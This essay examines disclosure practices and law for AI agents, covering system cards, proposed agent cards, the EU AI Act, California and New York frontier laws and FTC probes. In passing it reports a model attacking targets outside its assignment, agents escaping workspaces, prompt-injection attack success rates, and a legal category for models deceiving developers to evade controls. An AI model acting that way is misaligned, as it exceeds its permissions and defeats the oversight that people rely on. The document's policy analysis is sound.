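Defenders of the current system point out that some labs publish hundreds of pages about a model, and that they started before any law required it. These labs also publish results that reflect badly on them, which they would not do if they treated their cards purely as advertising. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card includes AISI's finding that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, and Anthropic published the test in which an automated attacker beat Claude Opus 5 in nine out of ten attempts. Some companies have also improved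 without being forced to, most notably IBM, whose score of 95 is the highest in the three editions of the Stanford index.

Critics reply that the companies choose what to disclose. In the University of Cambridge press release, Staufer describes a "weaker form of safety washing", in which developers publish reassuring frameworks and plenty about capabilities but little evidence about risk. He adds that many focus on the underlying model and neglect the agent built on it.

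The defence fits a few large labs, and the criticism fits most of the other products in the index. But the labs also choose what to disclose in ways that can mislead. OpenAI, for example, left AISI's finding out of its launch overview of GPT-6 Astra. Voluntary practices can also lapse. According to Stanford HAI, Google was so late with the model card for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments.

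The length of a system card is a poor measure of how open a company is. OpenAI covers three models and dots in the Astra card but gave Operator its own card, so comparing page counts would partly measure how companies divide up their documents. Much of a long card may also have little to do with agents. A better measure is how many specific questions a reader can answer from the card. Even in the very long Astra card, OpenAI left out the number of tasks and the scorer behind the 0.84 percent rate of severe problems for dots.

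Openness can also put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's 23.6 percent attack success rate from the Claude in Chrome pilot is easy for critics and competitors to quote. Staufer and colleagues found no comparable figure for Comet. A company with poor results can avoid bad publicity by publishing nothing, and customers can't tell it apart from a company that has good results but didn't publish them. I think this is the best argument for a common standard, because companies that disclose would no longer be singled out for it.

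### When withholding is reasonable

Security is a good reason to withhold some details for a while. Trail of Bits described working attacks on Comet ten months after its audit, and publishing them before Perplexity had fixed the flaws would have endangered users. But Perplexity could have announced at launch that an outside company had tested the browser, without describing any attacks. A provider can usually publish the date of a test, the number of attempts and the overall success rate without helping attackers much. It has more reason to withhold a classifier's exact threshold or a monitor's blind spots, because an attacker could use them directly.

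Trade secrets justify keeping some test material private. A realistic office test might contain customers' emails, and a company may have spent months writing its test cases. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness tests for generative models, proposes that companies in this situation disclose how they ran the test, including what they evaluated, under which constraints and with how much statistical confidence, even if the raw records stay private. Gray Swan already runs its agent benchmarks in much this way.

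Cost is a serious obstacle for small companies. A good agent-specific evaluation requires realistic accounts and websites, attacks that adapt to the product, and new runs whenever the model changes. A start-up that rents its model may struggle to afford this. Cost is a weaker excuse for IBM, Microsoft, SAP and Salesforce, which all have products in the enterprise category, where the most safety information is missing. Cost also doesn't explain why companies leave out facts they must already know, such as how to stop their agents. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to do this for four of the 30 products.

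### Proposed formats

Existing system cards mostly describe a system at one point in time. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a hazard-aware system card that keeps a running record of a system's safety and security problems. Every hazard would get a standard identifier, much as software flaws already do. Someone who read about a Comet vulnerability could then look up whether Perplexity had fixed it and in which version. This depends on companies recording their own failures promptly, which they have not always done.

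A machine-readable policy card would address the separate problem of unclear rules. It is a file that accompanies a deployed agent and lists, in a form that software can check, what the agent may do, what it must not do and when it needs approval. Anthropic's two guides to Claude in Chrome give conflicting information about purchases, and an automatic comparison could catch this kind of conflict before publication. A business could also compare the file with its agent's settings. However, the file can't stop a purchase unless the harness enforces its rules.

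People who manage agents inside companies want to know what each agent can access. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) asked practitioners what would help them explain and control agents. Nearly all wanted an inventory first, listing each agent's owner, location and status. They also wanted an agent card for each agent, showing its tools, its autonomy level and evidence of "least privilege", meaning that it has only the access its job requires rather than all of its user's access. Such a card would help reveal an agent in a Slack channel that uses its builder's login to show billing records to the whole team.

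Participants in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of early adopters who build multi-agent systems, asked for audit logs. One said the order in which agents interact is important for finding out why something happened. A public card can list which actions the product records and how long the provider keeps those records, though it can't include a customer's logs.

None of these formats would make test results easier to interpret, so several researchers have proposed standards for the evaluations themselves. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, argues that a disclosure template should fix the test set, the scoring procedure and the thresholds for decisions. Otherwise, a claimed improvement is only an assertion. Such a template would have required Anthropic to identify the test behind the "less than 0.08%" figure on its help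 page for Claude in Chrome. The survey also calls for outside scoring, which would be harder to arrange, but a template alone would still leave companies scoring their own products.

A complete card can still describe a dangerous agent. *AGENT-O* (2026), which proposes a structured card for healthcare agents, states that it measures whether a publication contains enough information, not whether the system works well or is safe. The publications it examined usually covered evaluation more fully than the system's configuration, governance or traceability, and some left out how humans review the agent's work. Commercial providers, by contrast, tend to describe the product in detail but not the tests, although readers need both.

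Formats also go out of date quickly. Only nine fields of the first AI Agent Index were unchanged in the second, a year later, according to the AI Agent Index website. A standard meant to cover everything would need constant revision, and small companies would probably fill it in badly. A short set of stable questions, with links to longer documents, is more likely to last.

### A minimum disclosure for agents

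The fields below would fit on about two pages, like the original model card. Most ask for information that the provider already has.

| Field | What the provider would enter | Gap it would close |
|---|---|---|
| Product and model | Version, current model, release date and date of the last change | Operator kept its name when OpenAI changed its model |
| Access and actions | Data, accounts and tools the agent can use by default | Anthropic's lists of restricted actions for Claude in Chrome don't cover sending email |
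| Approvals | Which actions need one, how long it lasts, who can turn it off, and whether software enforces it | Comet's entry reads "Not applicable" despite announced permission requests |
| Stopping and undoing | How to stop a task, what continues afterwards and what the user can reverse | Four products in the index have no documented way to stop |
| Identification | How websites and people can tell that they are dealing with an agent | 21 of the 30 products have no documented practice for telling people |
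| Records | Which actions the product logs, who can see the logs and when the provider deletes them | ChatGPT agent's compliance logs left out individual actions |
| Tests of the agent | Harness, safeguards, test set, number of attempts, scorer and results, including failures | 25 products have no published internal safety results |
| Outside tests | Tester, dates, access, payment and any right of the provider to block publication | Comet's audit stayed private for ten months |
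| Incidents and fixed flaws | What happened, when the provider noticed, whom it told and which version fixed it | Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach months later |
| Changes | Dated list of changes to the product and to the disclosure | Anthropic changed the rule on permanent deletion without a notice in the guide |
| Reason for each blank | Not done, done but withheld, or not applicable | "None found" can't distinguish an untested product from an unpublished test |

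For platforms such as Breeze, the maker would fill in the card for its standard configurations, and each business would add the connections and approvals it had changed.

Requiring a reason for each field left blank would take almost no effort and make the other fields much more informative. When Comet launched in July 2025, Perplexity could have entered "outside audit in April, details withheld for security" under third-party testing. Customers still would not have known how well the browser resisted attacks, but they could have asked for the audit results.

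## What the law requires providers to disclose

The AI-specific disclosure laws in the European Union, California and New York apparently don't require a provider to publish how often its agent follows malicious instructions in an email. Most of the duties in these laws apply to the underlying model, and the two American laws mainly address catastrophes. Consumer law covers everyday failures, but it mostly regulates statements a company has chosen to make.

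| Regime | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who must disclose | Who receives the information | What the duty attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office, downstream developers, the public | The model |
| EU AI Act, notice that people are dealing with an AI | Applies since August 2026 | The provider of the AI system | The person dealing with it | The product |
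| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Companies that train frontier models | The public and a state office | The model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Companies that train frontier models | The public and a state office | The model |
| US consumer protection law | In force | Nobody on a regular schedule | Investigators who demand documents | Statements and conduct |

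### Three audiences in the European Union

The AI Act divides information about general-purpose models among three audiences, and the public gets the least.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request a provider's technical documentation. Under Article 53, the documentation must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

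Downstream developers, the companies that build products on a model, must receive separate documents that give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The Act's list of minimum contents includes the intended tasks, the usage policy and how the model interacts with outside software, but it doesn't mention attack success rates. A company building an email agent could reasonably argue that weak resistance to prompt injection is a limitation it needs to know about, but the Act doesn't specify how precisely the provider must describe it.

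The only information Article 53 requires providers to make public is a summary of the content used to train the model. This summary may interest a novelist whose books are in the training data, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to connect their inbox to an agent.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta said it would not. For models with systemic risk, signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and, by the time of release, a "Model Report" on the model's risks and safeguards. They publish summaries of both only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive material. The AI Office may therefore have a much better safety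 report on a model than customers can read.

The code also sets deadlines for a signatory's first report of a serious incident, which goes to the authorities and not to customers. The signatory has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

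The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI is different because it applies to the product. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn this by their first interaction, unless it is already obvious. The rule fairly clearly covers a shop's support agent that answers customers by email. If Claude in Chrome drafts a single message and its user approves it, it is harder to say whether the recipient is interacting with an AI or with the user. In either case, the notice doesn't have to cover the agent's error rate, its permissions or who can read the conversation.

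### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are nearly the same law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an earlier version of RAISE in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments that followed brought it into line with California's law. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

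Both laws apply to companies that train a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenues, including those of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Section 1421 of New York's General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. No comparable rule covers user guides, so Anthropic could make an unannounced change to what Claude in Chrome may delete.

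Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card counts as the report if it contains this information.

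Most of the GPT-6 Astra results that matter to an inbox owner therefore go beyond what these laws require. OpenAI would have to summarise its assessments of biological and cyber risks, but it wouldn't have to report how often the model discloses data in a simulated office. The dots appendix is probably also voluntary, because a new product on an existing model doesn't obviously count as a new or substantially modified model.

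Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore tell that something was removed. But the rule covers only what a developer removes from a required document, so a company that never tested its browser agent doesn't have to explain why.

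The two states differ most in their deadlines for reporting a "critical safety incident". California gives developers 15 days from discovery, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened, or know enough to reasonably believe so, according to New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). Both states require a warning to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

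New York exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting in 2028. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the state may pass any report to other agencies.

New York is already preparing to enforce its law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November and that large developers must register by 1 January. A week after the portal opened, the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Being caught in a false statement would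 probably hurt a company with OpenAI's revenue more through lost reputation than through fines.

Congress could still override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would do so, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

### Most known incidents would probably fall below the threshold

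The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. In the bill text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
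- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. California uses essentially the same definitions.

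The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody and, as far as is known, caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI might have had to report it under the last definition if its agents' conduct counted as deceiving OpenAI and showed a greater risk of catastrophe, but the company could dispute both points. The Medicare case raises the same questions. An agent forwarding one person's medical emails to a thief would not meet any of the definitions. The European code is broader on this point because it can require a report of a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

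If every failed tool call or misdirected email were a critical incident, regulators would receive so many reports that they could easily miss an important one. A narrow definition of "critical incident" avoids this, but it leaves ordinary failures for someone else to collect, and neither state law assigns that job.

*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that in October a White House task force responded to the run of incidents by announcing an industry-wide mandate to notify the government and fix problems immediately. Congress has not turned this executive announcement into a statute with definitions and penalties.

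### How a safety statement becomes evidence

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices, so the FTC doesn't need a law about AI to investigate what companies tell their customers. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) applies the deception and unfairness tests to companies' statements about AI safety.

A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect the consumer's decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim, so a successful test run afterwards doesn't satisfy this requirement.

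A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to them or to competition do not outweigh it. General worry about advanced AI isn't enough. Neither test requires a provider to have broken a rule about system cards.

Suppose a provider advertises that its email agent "runs in an isolated workspace", but the agent runs on a cloud virtual machine with an open connection to the user's inbox. Whether the claim is deceptive depends first on how a reasonable customer would understand it.

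| What a customer might understand | Is it true of this agent? | Evidence the provider should have had beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't touch files on my own computer | Yes, if the virtual machine is properly separated | The configuration and attempts to break out of it |
| Other customers' agents can't see my data | Perhaps | Tests of the separation between customers |
| A malicious email can't make the agent send my data to a stranger | No, because the agent can read and send email | Prompt-injection tests of the agent with its real connections |

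An engineer would probably read the claim in the first sense, while many customers would assume the third. If the rest of the page is about keeping email private, the third reading becomes more reasonable and the claim more likely to mislead. The claim is almost certainly material, since people care about this when deciding whether to connect an inbox. A correction deep in a system card would help the provider only a little, because few customers would see it before signing up.

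The provider could avoid most of the problem by being more exact, for example "The agent runs on a separate computer, but it can read and send email from any account you connect". This wording is less attractive as advertising but much more useful to customers.

The audience and setting matter too. Brinsa points out that words like "sandboxed" and "monitored" may be harmless descriptive detail in one setting and testable product claims in another. Anthropic once told Claude in an evaluation prompt that it had no internet access, which was false because of a misconfiguration. No customer relied on that prompt, but the same statement in a sales presentation to a business buyer might be a testable product claim.

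Documents that a company writes for different readers can become evidence when they contradict one another. A launch post shows what the company promised, a system card shows what it had measured, and an incident log shows what it knew and when. If an engineer recorded an agent escaping its workspace in March and the marketing page still called the workspace isolated in June, those two dates could matter more than anything the company says later. An investigator would probably also ask why OpenAI's launch post for dots is more reassuring about users' control than the system card is. That contrast doesn't prove deception, since users do choose a dot's permissions and can set rules for it.

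The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will add to this. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts assessing whether a product is defective must consider how its maker presented it, including the instructions, and can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The directive compensates people for injury, property damage and the loss of private data files, but an embarrassing email sent by an agent would not necessarily qualify.

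### What the FTC has confirmed

On 30 September 2026 an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers but declined to comment further, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported the same day that the investigation had begun in the summer.

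Most of what the public knows about the contents of the FTC probe comes from unnamed sources. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency planned to demand information and testimony, including from the research group METR (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). A spokesperson then confirmed to CBS News that the first subpoenas had been issued (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Curi (2026) reports the latest step, the demands for testimony, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

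| Date in 2026 | Confirmed by an FTC spokesperson | Reported from unnamed people |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | The investigation exists and covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies | The FTC plans to demand documents and testimony, including from METR |
| 14 and 15 October | Both companies have received subpoenas about possible violations of consumer protection law | Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies |
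| 26 October | Anthropic executives have received demands to testify, as have people at other AI companies | |

The FTC has demanded documents but has not accused either company of breaking the law or found that either did. If the report about the demand's contents is right, the FTC asked for both marketing materials and safety records, which it would need for a deception case. The same records could also support an unfairness case, or they might not support any case.

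METR's role is unclear. Reuters lists it among those due to receive demands, but Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes it as under investigation. The FTC may only want evidence from METR, which evaluates other companies' models and helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has reasons to prefer a deception case. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed penalising Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that an unfairness case needs proof of substantial, unavoidable injury and that a developer shouldn't be punished because other people might misuse a general tool. The FTC later cancelled its order against Rytr. A deception case over a false claim about isolation would avoid that objection, because the company would have made the claim itself.

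But Ferguson has also rejected the idea that an agent's independence shields the company behind it. At an event on 25 September he compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to, and said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that businesses will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. He also expects the FTC to be able to enforce the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in late September. If so, signing such a commitment adds to a company's legal risk.

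State governments can bring similar cases. On 14 October a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The same argument could apply to a help page that overstates how well an agent resists attacks, though the suit isn't about agents.

### A browser agent on another firm's model

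A hypothetical start-up with 40 employees builds a browser agent on GPT-6 Astra, writes its own harness, and sells the agent to the public in California, New York and the EU. The agent sorts email and books travel. In the start-up's own tests, the agent revealed private information in response to 6 percent of malicious emails.

As the maker of the model, OpenAI has far more duties than the start-up. It must publish a framework and a transparency report in the US and a summary of training content in the EU. It must also give documentation about the model to the start-up and the reports described above to regulators.

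| | OpenAI | The start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under state law | Must publish | No duty |
| Report at the model's release | Must publish | No duty |
| EU documentation for downstream developers | Must provide it to the start-up | Receives it, with no duty to publish it |
| EU summary of training content | Must publish | No duty unless it changes the model heavily |
| Notice that people are dealing with an AI | For its own products | For its agent, where the rule applies |
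| Privacy notice | For the personal data it handles | For the personal data it handles |
| Test results for the finished browser agent | No duty | No duty |

Fine-tuning the model would rarely change this. Whether the state laws apply depends on how much computing power the company itself has used, and few start-ups could afford 10^26 operations. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

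Nobody has to publish the 6 percent figure. OpenAI may not know it, since the start-up wrote the harness and the confirmation rules. The start-up knows it but isn't a frontier developer. No AI-specific law requires either company to publish how often the agent emails the wrong person, which actions it takes without approval, how to stop it, or when the start-up switches to a cheaper model.

Some other laws apply after something goes wrong. If an attack exposes customers' personal data, European privacy law may require the start-up to notify a regulator within 72 hours, and to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A booking for the wrong week would not require this notice, because it exposes no data.

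Consumer law also applies once the start-up makes a claim. If it advertises that its agent "blocks malicious emails", the 6 percent result is strong evidence that the claim is misleading. If it publishes the 6 percent with a fair description of the test, it faces little risk from a deception case but may lose customers. It therefore has an incentive to write only that it "takes security seriously", which is too vague for anyone to test.

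Providers can still run a legal risk by saying nothing, because an omission can be deceptive if it leaves customers with a false impression. Brinsa notes that the FTC's policy on unfairness also mentions sellers who withhold important information or fail to generate it. But a regulator would find it much easier to prove that a published number was false than that a provider should have published a missing one.

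### Does liability make documents more accurate?

Supporters of liability argue that a company checks its claims more carefully when a false one can cost it money. The rule that a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it is especially useful for agents. The company has to find out whether a workspace is isolated before calling it that, and a lawyer may ask the engineers for a test that marketing staff would never have requested. Customers also have more reason to believe a number if the company could be punished for inventing it. New York's legislature expected these effects when it banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

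The opposing argument is that liability encourages companies to disclose less. A system card with hundreds of results gives an investigator that many statements to check, and a candid account of a failed safeguard can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Even an investigation that finds no wrongdoing is expensive. Curi reports that Anthropic has told prospective investors the FTC's inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. A competitor that published only slogans would have much less to hand over and explain.

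Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates probably depends on whether companies are allowed to stay silent. A company that must publish an attack success rate can reduce its legal risk only by measuring the rate properly and describing it honestly. If publication is optional, leaving the number out is easier. Current laws require many more statements to be accurate than they require companies to publish, so they probably encourage companies to say nothing about ordinary agent failures.

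New York's ban on misleading statements partly addresses this by exempting statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A similar exemption for agent tests would protect a start-up that published its 6 percent attack success rate and later learned that a stronger attacker could reach 30 percent. It shouldn't protect a start-up that kept advertising the lower rate after seeing the new result.
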